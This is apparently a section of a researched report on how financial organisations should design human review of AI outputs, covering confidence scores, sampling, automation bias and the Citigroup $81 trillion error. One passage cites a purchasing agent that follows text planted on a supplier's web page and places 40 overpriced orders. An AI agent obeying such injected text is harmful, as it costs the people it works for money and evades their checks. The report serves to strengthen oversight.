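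| MAS draft guidelines | According to the risk of the use | Oversee the AI in proportion to its risk | Financial institutions, with boards and senior management responsible | Proposed guidance as of June 2026 |
| Hong Kong circular of 2024 | Before an LLM's output reaches the user in investment advice, recommendations or research | Check factual accuracy | Licensed firms | Regulatory circular |
| RBI committee report of 2025 | Especially for medium- and high-risk uses of autonomous systems | Not specified | Nobody yet | Recommendations |

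## Choosing which outputs a person must review

The hypothetical authority has to decide for itself how many of its 10,000 fields an analyst should check. Its analysts can review every field, only those the software marks as uncertain, only those where a mistake would do the most harm, or a random sample. Each method misses errors that another would find, so most organisations will probably need to combine them.

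The authority's numbers in this section are invented. Suppose 2% of the fields are wrong, which makes 200 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 fields in a report are right is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so about 40% of the reports, roughly 160, contain at least one error. If the errors cluster in a few bad scans, they affect fewer reports.

### Reviewing everything

Reviewing every output is easy to explain and doesn't require predicting where the errors are. It suits outputs that are few and serious, such as enforcement notices.

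Human review is also slow and expensive. At one minute a field, the authority would need about 167 hours to review 10,000 fields. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while language model charges made up only 20–25%.

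People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors when they check long lists that are nearly all correct, for reasons the next section explains. If the authority's analysts review all 10,000 fields and catch half of the 200 errors, 100 errors remain.

### Reviewing what the machine flags

Many extraction tools give each field a confidence score, so the organisation can send the lowest-scoring fields to a reviewer. Suppose the authority's tool flags 1,500 fields, which contain 140 of the 200 errors. About 9% of the flagged fields are wrong, compared with 0.7% of the other 8,500.

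Suppose the analysts catch 80% of the errors on this shorter list, removing 112 and missing 28. Another 60 are in fields they never see, so 88 errors remain. The work takes 25 hours. Full review would remove more errors only if the analysts caught more than 112 of the 200, or 56%.

In this example the authority checks less and ends up with fewer errors, but the result depends on two assumptions. One is that analysts catch a much smaller share of errors in full review. If they caught 80% either way, full review would leave only 40 errors. The other is that the flags capture 70% of the errors. If the flags captured fewer than 125 of the 200, the analysts would remove fewer than 100, and full review would do better even with a 50% catch rate.

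### What a confidence score has to get right

*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

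A tool's scores can be well calibrated without separating right fields from wrong ones, and vice versa. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs its own average accuracy as its confidence. If the authority's tool gave every field a score of 98%, its average accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which 1,500 fields to check. A tool that gave every right field 99% and every wrong one 97% would separate them perfectly, but its scores would be poorly calibrated, and a manager who reviewed only fields scoring below 95% would miss all the errors.

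Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that calibration is what matters for deciding which answers to automate. This is true if the organisation uses a fixed threshold to keep errors below a certain rate. An authority with 25 hours for review can instead check the 1,500 lowest-scoring answers, which only requires scores that discriminate between right and wrong answers.

### How accurate stated confidence is

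The simplest way to get a score is to ask the language model how likely its answer is to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this on 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. Over several sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

For review, how the models' overconfidence changes with the difficulty of the task matters more than the average. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34% on average, but the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Their confidence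 fell too little as the task became harder, so the scores were most inflated where a reviewer was most needed.

Stated confidence tracked the true probability more closely in the models sold as "reasoning" models, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48 for the others. The others also gave confidence scores that were multiples of 5% about nine times in ten. This is a problem for a review queue, because if 3,000 fields all score exactly 95%, reviewers can't use the score to decide which to check first.

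These models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions that the researchers had kept private. It used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect to score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

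The two best-calibrated models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored worst, at 0.367. A bank that tests the larger model and then switches to the smaller one to save money may therefore lose the calibration it relied on. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence because it wastes reviewers' time but hides fewer errors. The test questions, such as naming the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, have little in common with reading a payslip.

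Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five fairly small models that anyone can download on financial charts and documents. Confidence scores taken from the models' own outputs differed from actual accuracy by 25 to 58 percentage points on average. With one of the scoring methods, which asks the model to assess its own answer, 87–94% of the mistakes had a confidence above 80%. A reviewer who checked only answers below 80% would have missed these mistakes.

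The researchers then calculated what share of answers an organisation could leave unreviewed if it accepted errors in at most 5% of them. The share was close to zero when one threshold applied to all five models. It reached about half on the easiest set of charts when the threshold was set for a single model and applied to a score the researchers had trained separately. The models were wrong on 39–65% of the questions overall, so an organisation could probably leave more answers unreviewed with a stronger model. But it would still have to set the threshold for its own model and documents, because no scoring method was consistently the best.

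The scores also separated right from wrong answers best when the model had to look something up, and often did little better than chance when it had to judge whether a statement was true. At the invented authority, the scores would probably be more useful for the amount of customer money than for the label "compliant".

### Errors the model repeats

Asking a model the same question several times gives another kind of score. If the answers differ, at least some are wrong, but they may also agree because the model is making the same mistake each time.

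In *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), three small models answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from the filings of large American companies, then answered them again eight times. Even when all eight new answers agreed with the original, the original was wrong in 15–23% of cases, depending on the model.

Wang then compared ways of choosing answers for review. A person who reviewed 20% of the answers at random would see 20% of the errors. If the answers were chosen using scores based on the model's output, such as the probability it assigned to its own words, the person would see 32–38% of the errors. Wang also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity while it produced the answer. With the probe, the person would see 38–45%. With the output scores, they would see only 7–25% of the wrong answers that the model kept repeating.

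The probe may do better because a model's internal activity contains information missing from its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an internal signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to stated confidence. But an organisation can use a probe only if it runs the model itself, and Wang's probes worked poorly on a different set of financial questions.

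These results make the authority's 70% look optimistic, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. Wang's models were wrong on 30–40% of the questions, so even a score that ranked every wrong answer first could have placed only half to two thirds of the errors in the reviewed 20%. If the authority's flags captured only 35% of its errors, the 1,500 flagged fields would contain 70 errors. The analysts would remove 56 of these, leaving 144 errors in total. Full review would then leave fewer errors, but it would still take almost seven times as long.

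### Flags based on the document

A model that misreads a smudged figure may assign a high probability to the wrong digits, since nothing in its output shows that the page was hard to read. The system in *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) therefore also measures how legible the text is around each value. It has the model read the invoice in two ways, once to fill in each field and once to list whatever values it finds. The first reading tends to invent values for empty fields and the second tends to overlook inconspicuous values, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

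Kumar measured each score by the probability that it ranks a right value above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's own probabilities, its stated confidence and its agreement over five attempts all scored between 0.69 and 0.74. A classifier that combined all the information reached 0.93. One trained only on features from the text recognition reached 0.90, slightly more than one trained only on the model's probabilities.

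Kumar also claims that if people reviewed the 20% of fields with the lowest scores, 99.1% of the rest would be right. This can't be correct as stated, because nearly 27% of all the fields were wrong. Even if every reviewed field were an error, almost 7% of all the fields would be wrong and unreviewed, so accuracy on the rest could not exceed about 92%. The paper's summary gives 99.1% as the accuracy in the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group. The test also covered only 267 fields and one model, and Kumar works for a software company.

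The combined score ranked fields well but was poorly calibrated at first. Kumar adjusted the scores to match actual results on a separate set of fields, which reduced the average gap from 20 percentage points to about 3 and hardly changed the ranking. An organisation with a few hundred checked fields of its own can make the same correction.

Other tools compare the outputs of several models or use one model to check another. *MADP* (2026) describes a pipeline that can have several models extract the same fields and flags any disagreement for a person to review. A bad scan may still cause all the models to make the same error, which this comparison would not catch.

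*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) found that a model judging a whole set of extracted fields missed mistakes that it caught when it had to score each field. The authority should therefore ask for 25 scores per report, one for each field, which also show the analyst which fields to check. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the scoring method. They describe teams that handle 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest, but a buyer would need to test whether that is enough for its own documents.

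### Reviewing by consequence

An organisation can also choose which outputs to review by the damage an error would do. The Business Times piece suggests considering the effect on the customer, the money at risk, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how uncertain the output is. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend involving a person in each decision for high- and medium-risk systems and monitoring low-risk ones. The OCC's tiers follow a similar idea.

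Reversibility is especially important because it determines whether a later check can still help. An analyst can correct a wrong dashboard entry at any time before the planning meeting, but a bank may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Even a reversible action can do harm before someone reverses it, as the child benefit suspensions did.

Classifying each action is safer than classifying each system. Kandikatla and Radeljić give fraud detection as an example of a system that people can monitor, while The Business Times lists suspected fraud among the cases that may need human judgement. Both can be right, because holding a card payment for ten minutes is much less serious than closing the customer's account.

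This method fails when people misjudge how others will use an output. The number of breaches in an auditor's report may seem like background information, but the head of payments supervision might later rank firms by it. The method also ignores how likely an error is, so reviewers can spend most of their time confirming important figures that the software almost always gets right.

Suppose five of the 25 fields largely determine which firms the authority visits, and its analysts review those five in every report, or 2,000 fields in total. If errors are spread evenly, 40 of the 2,000 are wrong, and at an 80% catch rate the analysts remove 32. That leaves 168 errors overall, but only eight in the five important fields. Reviewing the flagged fields instead would leave about 18 errors in those five, if the flags work equally well for every field. The table compares the methods, including a random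 sample of the same size as the flagged list.

| What the analysts review (invented figures) | Fields | Hours | Errors among them | Assumed catch rate | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 167 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged fields | 1,500 | 25 | 140 | 80% | 112 | 88 |
| Five important fields per report | 2,000 | 33 | 40 | 80% | 32 | 168 |
| A random sample | 1,500 | 25 | 30 | 80% | 24 | 176 |

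The 80% is probably too high for the last two rows. Only 2% of those fields are wrong, so the analysts may become less attentive.

### What one review is worth

A simple formula combines the likelihood of an error with its consequences. The expected value of reviewing one item is

p·c·L − k − (1 − p)·f·M

Here p is the probability that the item is wrong, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and k is the cost of the review. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, and M is the cost of each such mistake. The first term is the expected loss that the review prevents, and the last is the expected harm from false alarms.

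Suppose c = 0.8, L = €500, k = €2, f = 1% and M = €100. For a flagged field, p is 140 ÷ 1,500, or about 9.3%:

0.093 × 0.8 × €500 − €2 − 0.907 × 0.01 × €100 ≈ €34

For an unflagged field, p is 60 ÷ 8,500, or about 0.7%:

0.0071 × 0.8 × €500 − €2 − 0.993 × 0.01 × €100 ≈ −€0.17

On these numbers, the authority should review the flagged fields and leave the rest. The result for flagged fields is robust, but the result for unflagged fields is so close to zero that a small change reverses it. If an error cost €530 instead of €500, reviewing an unflagged field would roughly break even. If an error in the customer-money field cost €5,000, each review of that field would be worth about €25 even without a flag. The authority could therefore review all 400 customer-money figures and only the flagged entries in less important fields.

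The formula treats each error separately, which is wrong if one mistake leads to others. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads planted text on a supplier's web page and places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one.

One paper proposes a cost model in which the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If the expected harm from an action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it, and errors don't spread, total cost is lowest with no review. If errors spread at the rate the paper uses as an illustration, total cost is lowest when about 92% of actions are reviewed. According to the paper, nobody has yet estimated the model's values from a real system, so the model supports caution about errors that spread, but an organisation can't use it to determine what percentage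 of its own actions to review.

### When the formula doesn't decide

Some reviews are necessary even when the formula gives a negative value. If a customer has a legal right to have a person reconsider a loan refusal, the bank must provide that review no matter how rarely reviewers change the result. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such duties as a constraint on the calculation. In their method, the organisation first sets aside the actions that require a person, then looks for the cheapest way to handle the rest.

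The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Losing €500 is trivial for a large payment firm but serious for a family that depends on child benefit. An average loss can hide errors that fall mostly on one group, such as people whose names the software often confuses with others. An organisation can use a higher L for vulnerable people, but deciding how much higher is a moral judgement.

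Finally, someone may have to answer for a particular decision, such as an enforcement notice, so an official should examine the case first even if 500 previous reviews found nothing wrong. The Business Times piece also accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. It adds that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls, which helps prevent unnecessary reviews.

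### Sampling what nobody flagged

If analysts review only flagged fields, the authority can't learn how many errors are in the others. Because the analysts keep finding errors in flagged fields, the authority might conclude that its flags work well and miss the 60 errors in unflagged fields. That number could double after a software update without anyone noticing. The authority therefore needs a random sample of unflagged fields, even though random review is a poor way to remove errors.

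Suppose an analyst checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged fields and finds no errors. If 1% of the unflagged fields were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate among unflagged fields is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit, so a limit of 0.5% requires 600 fields without an error.

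A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. An error rate of 1% among 8,500 fields would mean 85 errors, more than the 60 in the example. At the true error rate of 0.7%, the analyst would find no errors in a sample of 300 about 12% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst notices every error in the sample. If the analyst catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Checking the sample takes five hours at one minute a field, and allowing more time or having a second person repeat the check is worthwhile. A later section explains how to measure the catch rate.

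It is better for the authority to draw the sampled fields from as many reports as possible. Checking all the unflagged fields in about 14 reports would also give roughly 300 fields, and would be quicker because the analyst opens fewer documents. But errors often cluster in particular reports, and a sample of 14 could easily miss those. The authority should also keep the selection unpredictable, so that a firm planting text to make its report look reliable can't be sure of avoiding a check.

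If the sample contains errors, the authority can use them to adjust its flags. Ten errors in 300 would suggest that about 3% of the unflagged fields, or roughly 280, are wrong. The authority should check whether the ten errors have a common source. If most come from scanned tables, it can flag every field from a scanned table until the supplier fixes the problem. If they have nothing in common, it can raise the score below which it sends a field to an analyst.

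## Setting up a review that can catch errors

The comparison of review methods assumed that the authority's analysts would catch half of the errors in a list of 10,000 fields and 80% of those in a list of 1,500. These catch rates affect the result as much as the choice of fields does. They depend partly on the analysts' screen, how many fields they check in a day, and what happens to them when they disagree with the software. Psychologists studied these questions in cockpits and control rooms long before banks had language models.

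### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists call the two forms of automation bias errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a misread salary although the payslip is open on the screen, and an error of omission by overlooking a page that never reached the tool.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

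Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attributed the bias mainly to attention, since people with several tasks look less often at the one the machine seems to be handling. Experts and beginners both showed it, as did teams and individuals. Neither practice nor instructions removed it, so a memo asking analysts to be careful will probably achieve little.

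Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In the invented authority, about one flagged field in 11 is wrong, compared with one in 50 across the whole list. This difference is the main reason for assuming a lower catch rate in full review.

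Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer practises the task and gradually loses the skill to do it. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens.

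Doctors may now have the same problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics. Doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall.

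Time pressure and self-interest can affect even a skilled, alert reviewer. Suppose a credit officer grants a loan against the model's recommendation. If the borrower defaults, the exception is recorded under her name. If she follows the model and turns away someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. Agreeing with the model is therefore quicker and safer for her, even when the bank has told her to use her own judgement.

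### Lenders who could overrule a model

The largest experiment on overseers in finance is not fully consistent with this account. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the participants earned more if they chose well.

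About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

The participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and also against Italians. But they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues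 therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take even good advice from software, rather than automation bias.

These overseers didn't distinguish between advice they should accept and advice they should reject, which is a problem for anyone designing a review. The stakes were small, about €4 a loan, and participants knew only the six characteristics of each applicant that the researchers showed them.

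Reviewers have done better when they had information the model didn't have. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sell goods to other firms on credit. All used a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit. Half received a slider to adjust the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

In the following two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider made payment performance worse but brought in more orders. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

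More recent evidence comes from a Chinese lender to small businesses. Its model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. On average, the officers added profit. They added more when their notes recorded details such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit, and less at the busiest hours and around public holidays, which the paper used as signs of fatigue. The data are observational and exclude applicants the officers rejected, so they can't show how many good borrowers were turned away.

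At the American online lender LendingClub, borrowers were chosen at random for human review. *Second Opinions* reports that the reviewers raised interest rates even for borrowers with identical credit profiles, and that their adjustments predicted defaults better than the algorithm alone. Reviewers who had to check information apparently noticed real risks, although some of the increases may have been due to excessive caution.

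People who replace the model do worse than people who correct it. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment with car loans in which automated underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. The human underwriters did as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. A bank that wants its loan officers to improve on the model's decisions should therefore probably ask them what they learned from the applicant rather than have them recalculate the score.

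A reviewer can also change how much other people trust the output. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI with advice over which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more often, which left them better off. But they did so mainly because a person was involved, not because they thought the advice was better, so the same effect could have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

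### Evidence from other professions

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

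Reviewers may still catch some errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting errors from the more demanding aim of "synergy", in which people and AI together outperform either alone. A reviewer who corrects ten errors and introduces 12 has detected errors but made the output worse. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models as capable as today's.

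Better software can also make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés with AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and accepted the AI's recommendation more automatically, and the effect came mainly from the experienced recruiters. A bank that switches to a more accurate tool shouldn't assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

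In a 2023 study by Wang, Ding and colleagues, forty clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments with and without AI, in random order. Their accuracy rose from 87% to 96% with the AI. The study is often cited as evidence of automation bias, which accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) treats this as a failure of human oversight. But fewer than 4% of the assisted diagnoses were wrong, so the AI misled the clinicians in fewer than 2% of cases while preventing many more errors.

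Trials with language models have since produced similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors, so the trial tested the doctors' checking more than the model.

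### Showing the source passage

An analyst can check a figure much faster if the screen shows the auditor's page next to it, with the relevant cell highlighted. Showing the source also seems to reduce misplaced trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

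However, sources don't always help reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The authority should therefore show reviewers the source passage instead of a link or footnote number.

Highlighting the source of each value mostly takes technical work, because the software has to record where it found the value. Highlighting also directs the analyst's attention to that place, even if the tool took last year's customer money figure from the wrong column, so the screen should show the whole table and its headings. Analysts still have to read the whole report to find omissions, because highlighting doesn't reveal them.

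Other explanations have mixed results in lending. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see which factors had influenced the algorithm most. They disagreed with it about as often as the other evaluators, but chose better cases to overrule, particularly when the factors didn't fit together. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though Lu gives no effect sizes in the interview. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports an earlier experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators did best with both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant.

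*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study with the opposite result. Participants without lending experience judged 12 loan applications, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Showing participants the predicted financial outcome of each choice as an explanation made them follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. They had no way to check the predicted outcome, whereas Lu's evaluators could compare the algorithm's factors with the applicant's file. An explanation seems to help when it gives the reviewer something to check, but otherwise it can just make the answer more persuasive.

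### Asking for a judgement first

Reviewers who decide before seeing the machine's answer can't copy it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its answer, some had to wait for the answer, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on wrong advice, compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

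People can also become too attached to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied only 19 veterinary radiologists. It found that those who recorded a provisional finding were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The question still needs a good test in lending. The AEA RCT Registry lists a loan underwriting experiment that varies whether participants see the AI's signal or the application first.

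An analyst can read the customer-money figure from the page and type it in before the machine's value appears, which might take ten extra seconds. Forming an independent view of whether a firm is compliant takes longer because the analyst has to read the firm's report, so the authority could reserve this method for important figures and a few labels, such as those likely to lead to enforcement. If the analyst and the machine disagree, the authority should have a second person look at the page instead of automatically accepting the first answer.

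### Requiring a reason for accepting

Many systems require reviewers to give a reason only when they reject an output, which makes agreeing the quickest way to clear the queue. If both choices require a short reason, reviewers no longer save time by agreeing.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) is the closest test. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Being accountable for other things, such as response times, didn't have this effect. The experiment tested accountability in general, not the effect of having to write an explanation for each case. The Chinese lender requires all its officers to explain every decision, so Chen and colleagues can't show whether the requirement improves decisions.

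Reviewers who have to write hundreds of reasons will soon paste the same sentence. It is better to ask for details they can supply only by looking at the document, such as a figure's page number and unit. For a loan refusal, the officer could name the strongest fact in the file for refusing and the strongest against. At 20 seconds each, reasons for the 300 recommendations in the earlier mortgage example would take 100 minutes, a large part of the officer's afternoon. If the bank isn't willing to pay for this time, it should reduce the number of cases that need review.

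### Limiting the volume

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study didn't measure how many errors the participants caught.

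A daily limit is a reasonable response, but research hasn't established what it should be. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at peak hours, which may reflect haste as much as tiredness. In a breast cancer screening trial with over a million women, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had the second of two readers examine each batch of mammograms in a different order from the first, so that they wouldn't both be tired when reading the same mammograms. This made no difference to how many cancers the readers found, and detection didn't decline as they worked through a batch. The trial is a reason not to assume that attention always fades, although its readers were trained specialists working through fairly small batches.

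An organisation can start by basing each reviewer's daily limit on the time a careful check takes. If a mortgage recommendation needs three minutes, an officer can handle 80 in a four-hour afternoon, so 300 would require almost four officers. The invented authority has a much easier task. If each of its three analysts checks 120 flagged fields a day, which takes two hours, they finish all 1,500 in just over four days. A limit works only if the software holds the remaining cases until someone reviews them, instead of releasing them at the end of the day.

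### Protecting the authority to refuse

The legal tests require a reviewer to have authority, but incentives can make that authority hard to use. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals from the European experiment and found that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. At the Chinese lender, officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues added less value, perhaps because they were trying to catch up.

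In July 2024, that lender began to judge officers explicitly by the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, the officers made better use of what they learned from applicants, and pressure to approve did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the model reduced their contribution more than before. The change wasn't a randomised test, and other conditions may have shifted at the same time.

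More freedom to overrule also carries risks. In Lu's experiment, too much disagreement led to worse decisions. In the European experiment, participants used their discretion partly to favour applicants like themselves. A bank can let its officers overrule the model without a manager's signature and still check afterwards for patterns, such as an officer making exceptions mainly for applicants from his home town. Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides in either direction, because the right number depends on how often the model is wrong. The organisation also has to accept delays, because a reviewer can't really stop a payment that must still go out by five o'clock.

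### Training and rotation

The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of general training don't protect people from wrong advice. Letting people see a tool fail may work better than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with a tool that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the tool fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though the researchers thought this might not completely prevent the problem.

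The authority could therefore train its analysts on its own tool's past mistakes, such as a table read in thousands instead of pounds, and have them find each error by checking the original report. Reviewers also need to learn afterwards which of their decisions were right. Participants in the European study complained that they lacked this feedback. A credit officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, but a colleague can recheck the page and give an analyst an answer the same day.

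Rotating people between tasks during the day may help them stay alert, though the mammography trial suggests this benefit isn't certain. Regular work without the machine should help them keep the skill that Bainbridge worried they would lose. Each analyst could extract all 25 fields from one report a month by hand, which takes about 25 minutes. I know of no trial that shows how much unaided practice is enough.

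### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

A second reviewer can miss the same error as the first, so adding one may not remove the need to redesign the first review. In April 2024, two people at Citigroup checked a payment entry, and both missed an error of almost $81 trillion. The fullest account is the Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). The error was in a manual entry, but a check of an AI's output would have been similar.

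In mid-March a sanctions filter blocked four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that the bank rarely used. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. The entry was then approved by a second official, whose job was to check it before the bank processed it the next morning.

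A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and Citi reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citi said its controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The third employee caught the error after seeing its effect on the balances, whereas the first two were looking at the entry itself. Another person checking the same unfamiliar screen might have missed the zeros too. That had happened at Citi in 2020, when three people approved a payment that accidentally sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. All three had misunderstood which boxes they had to tick to keep the money inside the bank.

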